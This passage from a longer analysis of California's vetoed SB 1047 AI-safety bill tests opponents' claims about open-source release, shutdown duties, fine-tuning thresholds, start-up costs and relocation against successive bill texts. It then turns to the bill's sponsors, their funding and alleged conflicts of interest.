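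Brookings doubts that removing the perjury clause made much practical difference, since perjury convictions are so rare. If that's right, supporters gave up little, and opponents had been warning founders about a small risk.

Opponents also asked Newsom for a veto on grounds that did not depend on anyone going to jail. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) argued that the bill would cause stagnation and that some of its mandates went further than the European Union's AI Act. NVCA's *Request for Veto* (2024), sent on 12 September, began with venture capital's role in funding risky young companies.

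It is less clear whether every opponent stopped making the jail claim. Chamber of Progress warned of four years in prison on an undated page that describes the bill as pending, so the page may predate the August amendments.

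## Would SB 1047 have ended open-source AI?

Critics made two arguments that SB 1047 would end open-source AI, often without distinguishing them. One was that the shutdown rule made open release impossible, because nobody can switch off a model that others have already downloaded. The other was that liability for modified copies made open release too risky, even where it stayed legal. The liability argument is harder to dismiss than the shutdown argument, which depends mostly on the bill's wording and which amendments had resolved by the end of August.

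Both arguments concerned future models. Every open model already available was too small for the bill to cover, and people could have kept fine-tuning those models freely. The dispute was over whether companies would still give away models that cost more than $100 million to train.

### Could a developer shut down a model it had given away?

The February text of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, its copies and its derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", meaning any individual, company or other non-governmental group. Read literally, that included a university laboratory in another country running its own copy. The developer couldn't have stopped that copy without building a remote off-switch into the model, and the laboratory could probably have removed the switch.

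This wording lasted until May. Brookings claims that earlier versions "unambiguously required developer control" of a model before the shutdown rule applied, but the February text doesn't support that. Open-source developers had good reason to complain.

Even so, the February text allowed developers to release a covered model openly, because the shutdown duty ended once the developer had made a "positive safety determination". On the supporters' website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* described open release as lawful if the developer ran safety tests and reasonably determined that the model lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities. This description understated how strict the test was in the early versions, which required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such capabilities, including any that outside experts could bring out by deliberately fine-tuning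 the model.

The California Legislature's 5 June text dealt with most of the complaint. It limited the shutdown to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models offered under a licence granted to everyone on the same terms, as open-source licences generally are. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes a CalChamber letter that called these exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". CalChamber was right that the drafting was hard to follow, since one sentence used three negatives, but the bill's substance had moved a long way towards the critics' position.

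Y Combinator's letter that month still called the kill switch a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”*. That description fit the May text better than the June text.

Committee staff then tried to simplify the definition and created a new ambiguity. From 20 June, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of the following": the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". That last phrase applied only to derivatives.

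| Version (2024) | What the developer had to be able to stop | Did this include a copy on a stranger's own computer? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 16 May | The model, copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Yes, read literally, unless the developer could rule out hazardous capabilities |
| 5 June | The same, on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator | No |
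| 20 June and 3 July | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Unclear |
| Enrolled text | Training, and covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | No |

The California Legislature's 3 July text kept the June wording, and a lawyer could have argued for either a narrow or a wide reading of it. On the narrow reading, a downloaded copy was a derivative, because the bill's definition of derivatives began with unmodified copies, so the developer had to be able to stop only the copies it controlled. If "a covered model" already included every copy in the world, limiting the derivatives clause to copies under the developer's control would have had no effect on unmodified copies. On the wide reading, a covered model remained a covered model after its release, and the Legislature had put no limit on the line about covered models.

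The committee's explanation supports the narrow reading. Staff wrote that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than into the model. They added that the open-source community could "rest easy", because downloaded models wouldn't contain a permanent kill switch. If a California court had found the wording unclear, it could have consulted this analysis.

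However, the same amendments had removed the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. On the wide reading, the June text was stricter than the February one, because it would have stopped developers from openly releasing even a harmless covered model. A court would probably have avoided such an odd result, but a company about to publish a model that had cost over $100 million would still have wanted the wording fixed first.

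The California Legislature fixed SB 1047's shutdown requirement in August. The enrolled text required a developer to be able to stop "a covered model controlled by a developer", and it changed "any of the following" to "all of the following". After the second change, a developer could no longer argue that it complied just by being able to stop its own training runs.

One shutdown requirement could still have applied to other people's copies of a model. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down the machines of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, even if the machines were only running such a model. This would have affected very large customers.

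### Li's op-ed and the July text

Fei-Fei Li published the best-known version of the open-source argument in Fortune on 6 August, when the 3 July text of the bill was current. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (2024), she predicted that the bill would "shackle open-source development". CalChamber circulated the argument the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*.

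Li wrote that every model over a certain threshold would have to include a kill switch, which would "devastate the open-source community". The July text required the developer to be able to enact a shutdown, and didn't require anything inside the model. If this applied only to copies the developer ran, it could have complied by being able to turn off its own servers. Li's conclusion follows if the requirement also covered copies on other people's computers, because only something built into the model could reach them. Her interpretation was possible, but she presented it as fact.

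The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the narrow reading in his reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*. "As I understand the latest version of the bill", he wrote, the requirement didn't apply once an open-source model had left the original developer's control. Brookings called the question of whether Li had misrepresented the bill "more ambiguous" than the other cases it examined. The bill's wording does seem ambiguous, but Li could have learned from the committee's analysis that its staff had meant to exclude downloaded copies.

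Her other statements about the bill were further from the text:

- Li warned that developers would be reluctant to build on programs that might "be deleted". A full shutdown meant stopping a model, not deleting it. The June committee version did let the Attorney General ask a court to order deletion, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat, and only against the person responsible for the violation.
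- She wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the model's original developer liable. She left out that the developer had to have trained a covered model and broken one of the bill's rules. Misuse alone wasn't enough.
- She described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million. For a newly trained model, the bill required both.

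The last mistake affects her argument about universities. Li acknowledged that academic models were too small for the bill to cover, but worried that more public investment would bring them within it. Under the actual definition, a university would have had to spend over $100 million on computing for a single model before the bill applied. As computing became cheaper, a university could have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without being covered.

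Li argued more convincingly that universities depend on models that other people release. Students can't study the inside of a frontier model unless its developer publishes the parameters, and few universities could afford to train their own. If large companies had stopped publishing their models, academic research would have suffered even though the bill placed no duties on academics. The shutdown rule, on its likelier reading, didn't require companies to stop, so whether they would have depends on the liability argument.

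### Who would have answered for a modified copy?

Once a model is public, anyone can retrain it, and some of the retrained versions may be more dangerous than the original. At some point, whoever retrained the model ought to take over responsibility from the original developer. SB 1047 set that point by the amount of computing used in the retraining.

Under the February text, a fine-tuned copy remained a derivative of the original model however much it was changed. Brookings, which otherwise defended the bill against its critics, listed this among the bill's "real problems" because one company could keep altering another's model without taking on the liability. The 5 June text set a cutoff, at 25 percent of the computing used for the original model, beyond which a copy no longer counted as a derivative. The committee amendments replaced that percentage with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP.

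For a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, the fixed threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP is about 30 percent of the original training compute, so the developer was responsible for slightly more fine-tuning than under the earlier 25 percent rule. But the percentage falls as models grow, to 10 percent for a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP and 3 percent for one trained with 10^27. Above 1.2×10^26 FLOP, the fixed threshold was more generous to the original developer than the 25 percent rule.

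The committee's staff doubted that even this was workable. They compared the threshold, measured in tokens, with how little fine-tuning it takes to change a model's behaviour. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model processes. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, GPT-4's initial training used 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens.

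If each token takes the same amount of computing in fine-tuning as in training, 30 percent of GPT-4's training would be 3.9 trillion tokens. Someone could therefore have fine-tuned a similar model on nearly 20 million times as much text as it takes to start changing the model's behaviour, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the result. (GPT-4 itself was too small to be a covered model, so this is only an illustration.)

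Staff concluded that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range. Their comparison shows that the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a fine-tuned model differs from the original, but not that 200,000 tokens can make a safe model dangerous. A hundred examples might teach a model to answer in legal prose or to stop refusing certain requests, but teaching it to design a weapon it knew nothing about would probably take many more. "Guarantee" was also too strong, since the bill then asked only for "reasonable assurance".

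The more immediate problem for open release is probably that people can strip out a model's refusals. Brookings reports that committed individuals can remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The developer of an open model therefore can't rely on having trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The model has to be acceptably safe without those refusals, which in practice means it must lack the dangerous knowledge or skill.

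A high threshold left the original developer answerable for strangers' work, but lowering it would have put a frontier company's duties on people who couldn't carry them out. If responsibility had passed to the fine-tuner at 200,000 tokens, a hobbyist with a hundred examples would have become the developer of a covered model and had to write safety protocols and pay for audits. Staff kept the threshold where it was and let a state agency revise it from 2027, once there was better evidence about how much fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model unsafe.

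### The $10 million threshold

In August the Legislature added the $10 million spending condition to the computing threshold for fine-tuners. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer remained responsible for any copy whose fine-tuning fell below either limit.

The Legislature almost certainly intended that, although the faulty definition of derivatives described earlier didn't quite achieve it. A developer couldn't have relied much on the mistake, because the developer's safety protocol still had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Releasing the original model was also unlawful if it posed an unreasonable risk of enabling a critical harm.

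The new $10 million condition gave fine-tuners less immediate relief than it seemed to. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 FLOP would cost $30 million, so anyone who reached the computing threshold would already have spent three times the new minimum. The condition would have made a difference only after the price of computing had fallen by more than two-thirds. It was still useful, because cheaper computing might otherwise have brought people with modest budgets over a threshold meant for large companies.

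The $10 million threshold did not address the original developer's main worry, because someone who spent $2.50 on removing a model's safeguards was far below both that threshold and the one of 3×10^25 FLOP.

### The case that survived the amendments

The open-source critics' best argument against the final text is that the same rules would have been harder on open developers than on closed ones. Both would have had to take "reasonable care" over safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model, but a company that has published its model can do none of this for copies already downloaded. The open developer would therefore have had to get its safeguards right before release.

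Several details of the enrolled text added to the difficulty:

- Developers had to take reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible, to ensure that others could trace the actions of a model and its derivatives, and any resulting critical harms, back to them. This duty wasn't limited to copies the developer controlled.
- Because courts would have compared safety protocols across companies, an open developer's precautions might have looked weak if most of its competitors kept their models closed.
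- Any contract term that tried to waive liability under the bill, or to shift it to users in exchange for access, was void. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, and that disclaimer would have been no defence here.

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that it is essentially impossible for companies that release their code to track every change others make or to ensure that an off-switch still works. He thought compliance would remain "a significant burden" despite the amendments. The objection about tracking changes was still fair to the enrolled text, but the one about the off-switch no longer was, because the text didn't require one for copies outside the developer's control.

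Researchers opposed to the bill also argued that nobody could show a model was safe in every possible use. Brookings quotes a letter from Caltech researchers that called this "virtually impossible", and agrees with them about the science. But the bill at the time asked only for "reasonable assurance", a less strict standard than the one they criticized. Their point still matters in a weaker form, because if experts can't fully discover what a model can do, a developer can't be very confident about how a jury will later judge its decision to publish.

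Some groups with concerns wanted the bill amended rather than defeated. The June committee analysis lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Oakland Privacy under "support if amended". Neither group stood to lose money under the bill, unlike the trade associations on the opposition list. Committee staff printed arguments from three supporters and two opponents at the end of the analysis but did not include either group's reasons, so a member who relied on it would have learned that they wanted changes but not which ones.

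### Did negligence law already apply?

Defenders of the bill replied that a developer who published a dangerous model could already face a lawsuit. Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* cited it as existing law. Brookings argued that the bill therefore affected open release only to the extent that it demanded more care than existing law did.

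This is a good answer to the claim that SB 1047 invented liability for careless release, but a weaker one to the claim that the bill would have changed developers' behaviour. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to sue and prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, and a court may hesitate to blame a company for a crime committed by a stranger using its product. In 2024, nobody could be sure how courts would apply that law to a freely downloadable model. SB 1047 would have settled some of the uncertainty against developers by writing duties into statute, requiring annual audits, and allowing the Attorney General to sue for large penalties.

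The reply also fits the enrolled text better than the July text Li was criticising. The enrolled text used "reasonable care", a term from negligence law, while the July text still used "reasonable assurance", which probably demanded more.

According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener supported open models and defended the bill as a way to encourage developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the people who build on their work. He cited the $10 million threshold and the words "controlled by the developer" as responses to the open-source community. Both changes helped people who download models. The original developer, who decides whether to release a model, got clarity on the shutdown requirement but remained liable for modifications that cost less than the threshold.

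The bill would probably have made some companies more reluctant to publish their most powerful models, but that is far from ending open-source AI. Smaller models would have been unaffected, and companies could still have released a covered model if it posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill was meant to prevent the release of models that did pose such a risk. The hard cases were models whose danger nobody could measure well. Opponents feared that lawyers would tell companies to keep those models closed, while supporters thought such caution was appropriate because a company can't take back a model it has released.

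### Open releases since 2026

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and large developers have kept releasing open models since. This counts against any prediction that state regulation of frontier AI would by itself end open release.

SB 53 is weak evidence about the effects of SB 1047, because it mainly requires developers to disclose information, whereas SB 1047 would have made some releases unlawful and exposed developers to penalties based on the cost of training. A company might be willing to publish a safety report with an open model, but not to release the model at all if a court could later call the release unreasonable.

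Companies also open or close their models for commercial reasons. They may publish a model to attract programmers or undercut a rival, and may stop so they can charge for access, so a rise or fall in open releases would be weak evidence of the law's effect. Many open models are also smaller than their developers' best ones, and SB 1047 would not have covered any below either its computing or its cost threshold. A better test would be whether companies openly release models above both thresholds while facing liability for what others do with cheaply modified versions.

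## Would SB 1047 have burdened start-ups and driven AI companies out of California?

SB 1047 would have imposed a developer's duties on very few start-ups, namely those that could spend over $100 million on computing for a single model or tens of millions on fine-tuning someone else's. Opponents had a better argument that the bill would affect start-ups indirectly, because many AI start-ups build on models that larger companies train. Their argument about relocation was weaker, since leaving California would not have reliably exempted a company from the bill.

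### Three start-ups

Suppose three start-ups use the same covered model. The first pays for access and writes ordinary software around it, the second spends $2 million on computing to fine-tune its own copy, and the third spends $12 million to do the same. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, the price at which the bill's two main thresholds coincide, the enrolled text of SB 1047 would have treated them as follows.

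| Start-up | Fine-tuning compute | At least 3×10^25 FLOP? | Over $10 million? | A developer under the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds software on the model | None | No | No | No |
| Spends $2 million on fine-tuning | 2×10^24 FLOP | No | No | No |
| Spends $12 million on fine-tuning | 1.2×10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | No |

The $12 million company would not have counted as a developer, because a fine-tuner had to meet both the spending and computing thresholds, and this company met only the first. Brookings described the bill as covering models altered by fine-tuning "for over $10 million", which would wrongly include this company. The company would have become a developer only if the price of computing fell by 60 percent, so that $12 million bought 3×10^25 FLOP, or if the state agency lowered the computing threshold after 2026.

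The bill could also have placed smaller duties on start-ups. Its ban on retaliating against whistleblowers applied to a developer's contractors as well as the developer. A start-up that rented out a very large computing cluster would have had to identify certain customers, and could have paid up to $50,000 for a first violation.

### "Regardless of training costs"

In its August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill "applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs". This was true in a narrow sense, because the 3 July text, then current, had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning. But it did have a computing threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP, which the firm quoted in its next paragraph. That much computing would have cost about $30 million at the price assumed above.

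Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. It reasoned that copies modified by means other than fine-tuning counted as "covered model derivatives" however little the modification cost. But the bill put its safety duties on developers, and a start-up that connected a covered model to a search tool would have made a derivative without becoming a developer. Brookings likewise concluded that the firm had misconstrued the word "developer".

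The firm had a better point about the state agency's power to change the thresholds. Under the June and July versions, the agency could set how much fine-tuning made someone a developer, starting in 2027. It had to target the models posing the greatest risk, but there was no minimum cost, so it could in principle have chosen a threshold that a $2 million project would cross. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had assured members that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million, and that only the Legislature could change this figure. The $100 million minimum protected companies training new models, but not those fine-tuning existing ones. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, added in August, closed that gap.

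Andreessen Horowitz also called it "a virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. It noted that at least three existing models had used more than 3×10^25 FLOP, and that the computing used in training was growing about fourfold each year. But 3×10^25 FLOP was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, and these models had been trained from scratch. The bill covered such models only if their training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million.

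The firm's appeal to Moore's law, the observation that chips keep improving at little extra cost, works against its argument, because cheaper computing would have taken models below the bill's $100 million training-cost threshold. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm explaining the bill to businesses that July, called that threshold the key figure to watch. Brookings reports that legislators added the cost test so that smaller companies could benefit from cheaper computing without coming under the bill.

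A few start-ups would still have crossed the threshold, because investors were giving them enough money to train very large models. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, asked why a company that could afford such a model couldn't afford basic safety practices. Whether it could depends on what those practices would have cost, which few people on either side had estimated.

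### What would compliance have cost?

Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimated the time and cost of such tests at the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June, after Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what they involved. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he said that testing the models then available took "single-digit weeks" and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and single-digit millions. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be less than 10 percent of the training cost.

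Painter based this on his impression of current practice rather than a published calculation, and he warned that costs would vary between companies. METR took no position on the bill, but Wiener had brought him to answer technical questions, and a law requiring more tests might have increased demand for METR's work. The bigger limitation is that he was asked only about testing, while the bill also required annual outside audits, detailed records and protection against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. Protecting against such attackers could easily have cost more than the tests.

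Companies were already paying for some of what the bill required, though. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised similar steps at a meeting in Seoul the month before. For a company keeping those promises, SB 1047 would have mostly added the cost of audits, paperwork and legal advice, while a new company would have had to pay for the promised steps as well.

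The opponents' main documents were vaguer about costs:

- Andreessen Horowitz said that sworn certificates would "substantially increase" start-ups' costs because they would need outside lawyers, but gave no amount.
- Chamber of Progress quoted its own legal counsel on the "substantial upfront investment" the bill would demand, also without an amount.
- CalChamber wrote that a sum "could amount to many millions", but it was talking about fines, not the cost of complying.
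- OpenAI (2024) gave no cost figure in the letter it sent Wiener on 21 August.

AEI's *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* accused safety advocates of "dramatically underplaying" how extensive SB 1047's requirements were. That was a reasonable complaint about people who called the bill light-touch without estimating the cost of its security and audit rules. The Assembly committee's staff told members that the bill would not create "exorbitant costs for startups". To support this, their opening summary cited the $100 million threshold and the overlap between the bill's requirements and what developers already claimed to do, but it gave no cost estimate.

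Andreessen Horowitz was probably right that compliance would have favoured the largest companies, at least among those the bill covered. The cost of testing a model doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of training it. If testing cost $5 million for both, it would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.5 percent to that of a $1 billion one. This would have mattered to a new laboratory competing with Google, but not to a start-up selling accounting software.

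### Start-ups that depend on larger models

The two opposition witnesses at the June hearing were CalChamber's Ronak Daylami and a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company whose customers included farmers and the Nature Conservancy. The scientist conceded that "our AI model would not be covered by this bill in all honesty", but opposed it anyway, arguing that rules for big companies' models "trickle down" to the small companies that adapt them. The scientist said nobody could build a business on a model that might be shut down because other people had misused it.

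A company with no duties under the bill can still suffer if its supplier raises prices, delays a model or withdraws it, so Lovely's point about wealthy start-ups doesn't resolve this concern.

Testing costs alone would probably not have raised prices much. If a developer spent $5 million on tests and passed it all on to 1,000 business customers, each would pay $5,000 more per model. The delay would have lasted weeks, based on Painter's figures.

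Losing access to a model would have been much worse for start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz warned that they could "suddenly lose access" if the Attorney General obtained a shutdown order. The enrolled text no longer mentioned such orders by name, but a court could still have granted an injunction or any other relief it thought appropriate. The bill required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure before shutting down a model, but not whether their customers' businesses would survive. Daylami said at the hearing that a shutdown could also cut off harmless products built on the same model. Start-ups already face some of this risk because suppliers can retire models for commercial reasons, but a court order might give them less warning.

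Developers might also have withheld models, especially open ones, because they feared liability. Lovely quotes Meta's Yann LeCun predicting that without open-source AI, "AI start-ups will just die". LeCun exaggerated, since existing open models and new ones below the thresholds would have remained available, and many start-ups pay for closed models. But a start-up that needed to run and modify the most capable model on its own computers would have had a problem if nobody published one.

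The weather scientist was less convincing about the company's own liability. The scientist told Irwin that if an arsonist used a forecast to choose a dry day, "I am liable for that". SB 1047 would not have made the company liable, because the company wasn't a developer. Even for developers, the bill didn't count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The scientist also thought the company's total spending on training might eventually reach $100 million, but the bill applied that threshold to each model separately.

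The upstream argument is sound, but its weight depends on how the large developers would have responded to the bill. When Irwin asked the opposition what would happen if the bill slowed development, neither witness estimated how many models developers would withhold or how much prices would rise.

### Would leaving California have helped?

Chamber of Progress predicted that technology companies would "flee the state", taking their tax revenue with them. OpenAI wrote that the bill would lead the state's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to leave. Daylami said more cautiously at the hearing that CalChamber was "worried" about businesses choosing to develop AI in "states next door".

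Wiener replied that the bill's reach, like that of California's privacy law, depended on whether a company did business in the state, not where it developed its model. Lovely thought an exodus unlikely for the same reason.

SB 1047 did not say clearly whether it applied to developers outside California. The state's privacy law expressly applies to companies that do business in California, but SB 1047 had no such clause. It defined a developer as any "person" who trained a covered model, without saying where. Courts generally presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers could avoid the bill by leaving the state.

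A court might well have treated the bill's duties differently depending on where the regulated conduct took place. California has a strong claim to regulate what companies offer to Californians. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let the state ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of them. By similar reasoning, California could probably have stopped a Texas company from offering Californians an unreasonably dangerous model. It would have found it harder to tell that company what to do in its Texas laboratory before training began.

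Andreessen Horowitz's legal arguments are also in tension. The firm argued that the bill couldn't reach companies outside California, but also that it unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states. The firm's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* similarly objects to state AI proposals for their "extraterritorial effects". Lawyers often make alternative arguments like these, but anyone predicting relocation has to choose between them. Companies had less to gain by leaving California if the bill would still affect them in other states.

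Incorporating outside California would not have exempted a company from SB 1047, because the bill didn't depend on where a company was incorporated. OpenAI nonetheless quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions". Moving only the training to Nevada would not have helped much either if the developer kept its offices and customers in San Francisco. A company that moved its staff and training but kept selling in California would have had a better legal defence against the duties that applied before training. To be reasonably sure of escaping the bill, it would also have had to stop offering the model in California, which Lovely describes as the world's fifth-largest economy.

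Withdrawing a model from California could still have made sense if it earned little there and carried a serious risk of liability. A company might have delayed a Californian release until other developers had tested the law in court. Other companies might have put new laboratories elsewhere because they expected California to pass stricter laws later, whatever SB 1047 required.

Andreessen Horowitz's best evidence was that Apple and Meta had recently decided to hold back some AI products in the European Union because of its regulations. This shows that large companies sometimes withhold products from a rich market. But according to the article it cited about Apple, the cause was an EU law on large technology platforms, not the AI Act, and neither example involved a company moving its developers.

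The firm's evidence on relocation was weaker. California ranked ninth among states for new technology businesses in 2023, and both San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs since 2022. Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas, and Apple had planned a large campus in North Carolina. All of this happened before SB 1047. It may show that California was already an expensive or difficult place to do business, but it doesn't indicate how many more companies would have left because of a law covering a few very large models.

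OpenAI didn't connect its prediction that engineers would leave California to any particular duty in the bill. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported Wiener's complaint that OpenAI's letter failed to criticise "a single provision of the bill". That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to a state board and the Attorney General handling national-security risks, but it didn't explain why that arrangement would make engineers move.

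### Evidence from SB 53

SB 53 also offers some evidence on these predictions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Its main duties apply to developers that use an extraordinary amount of computing power and have annual revenues above $500 million. Developers that meet only the computing threshold have lighter disclosure duties.

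According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in July 2025 raised the revenue threshold to $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A revenue test helps a young company that has raised a lot of money and spent it on training but has few sales. SB 1047 would have given that company the same duties as Google. Legislators evidently took the objection seriously, which gives some support to the view that training cost alone was a poor way to identify companies able to comply.

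Companies' spending on SB 53 compliance could help estimate the cost of the safety plans and reports that SB 1047 also required. It would reveal little about the cost of SB 1047's shutdown capability or annual audits, because SB 53 requires neither. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) described auditing requirements in the July version of SB 53, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Compliance spending also wouldn't include the cost of defending a lawsuit over an unreasonable release.

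Data on where companies are based are similarly limited. If AI companies stay in California under SB 53, that counts against the claim that any state law on frontier models will drive them away, but a stricter law might have had a different effect. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, written after SB 1047 was vetoed, described California as home to many of the world's leading AI companies. Opponents can reply that the companies stayed because of the veto.

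Venture funding is even harder to interpret. A few very large deals can dominate a year's total, and investors may be responding to a new model or to interest rates. California's share of national AI funding would be more informative than the total, because national trends affect every state. But most start-ups have no duties under SB 53, so even a fall in California's share might have another cause. If a developer launched a model everywhere in the United States except California and blamed SB 53, that would be much stronger evidence that state rules can keep products out of the state.

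### Would China have taken the lead?

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that California risked losing developers to other countries, including China. OpenAI made the milder claim that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage.

Andreessen Horowitz's source for Chinese progress was a *New York Times* article from July 2024, when no such law was in force. A narrow lead would have made any delay more serious, but it isn't evidence that SB 1047 would have caused a long one. The bill would have let China overtake the United States only if it had delayed American developers by more than their lead. A few weeks of testing probably wouldn't have been enough. Fear of liability might have delayed releases for longer, but neither letter included an estimate of how much.

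American developers were also unlikely to move to China. Andreessen Horowitz itself cited presidential orders treating China as a security threat. More plausibly, American companies would have stopped publishing their best models, and start-ups would have built on Chinese open models instead. The bill's definition of a developer had no exception for foreign companies, but California would have struggled to collect a penalty from a Chinese company with no assets in the state. The China argument therefore depends largely on whether SB 1047 would have discouraged open releases.

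Chinese progress since 2024 can't settle this, because it happened without SB 1047.

The bill might also have protected the American lead, because it required developers to guard against sophisticated thieves before training began. A foreign government that stole a model's parameters would benefit from more than $100 million of training without paying for it. Andreessen Horowitz mentioned the security rules only as an example of the bill's burdens.

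## What had been checked on the safety advocates' side?

SB 1047's three sponsors were non-profits with no AI models of their own, so they had less money at stake than the companies and investors opposing the bill. But a researcher who led one sponsor's parent charity also owned part of an AI security company, and all three sponsors made claims to staff that no independent party had checked.

### The sponsors and their money

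The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said the charity created the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for advice. He said the fund gave technical help with the bill, while Wiener and his staff "made the final call".

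Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that treats advanced AI as a possible source of catastrophe, was a major donor to the charity. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) lists four grants totalling about $12.5 million. Open Philanthropy (2023) described the October 2023 grant as an "exit grant" to cover about a year's operations, a period that would have included most of the fight over SB 1047. We can't tell from these grants who paid for the Action Fund's lobbying.

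In July 2024, the technology publication Pirate Wires alleged a more specific conflict of interest involving Dan Hendrycks, who directed the charity. He had publicly defended SB 1047 since its introduction and testified for it on 2 July. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up selling AI security tools, which launched publicly two weeks after he testified. By then the bill required outside audits, and Pirate Wires argued that Gray Swan could profit from them.

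Hendrycks replied that these audits would resemble an accounting firm's, checking whether a company had done what it promised, and that Gray Swan didn't plan to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that auditors would still need test results, which Gray Swan's tools could supply. On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) said it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, as Fortune (2024) later reported.

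Pirate Wires was right that a law requiring more testing would help companies that sell testing tools, whether or not they do the audits. The evidence is weaker that Hendrycks designed the market for himself. The March text of the bill mentioned outside audits only "as appropriate". They became a requirement in June, after staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested something similar and quoted the Future of Life Institute, another supporter of the bill, in favour of it. Hendrycks removed his direct financial interest by giving up his stake in Gray Swan, but only after he had testified. Legislators had little chance of knowing about the company unless he told them himself.

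Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. According to The American Prospect, Musk endorsed SB 1047 in late August, days after the two men discussed it. The bill might have handicapped xAI's rival OpenAI, but it would also have regulated any xAI model that was large enough, so advising xAI didn't clearly give Hendrycks a reason to support or oppose it.

Encode Justice, the second sponsor, is a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 while growing up in San Jose. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reported that Revanur named the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, as its main funder in 2023. The organisation, now called Encode, says on its 2026 website that it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies. By 2026, its listed funders included the Future of Life Institute, another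 prominent supporter of the bill.

The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action (2024), belongs to a national network that campaigns on economic power. InfluenceWatch's *Economic Security Project Action* traces an affiliated group to the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes. In its letter to Senate Judiciary, the sponsor wrote mainly about competition. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing and models that smaller companies needed, and it supported rules against price discrimination. In a May press statement, the sponsor also praised the bill for making room for AI that benefits the public.

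### Pandemics and the power grid

Ari Kagan, speaking for Economic Security California Action at the Assembly hearing in June, made the starkest claim. Kagan said the bill dealt with AI's ability to "wipe out the electric grid" of California or cause another global pandemic, and called these "risks that current models do not pose but the next generation may". Kagan, who had founded a start-up that helped non-profits build donation software, had two minutes to speak and cited no research on biology or electricity.

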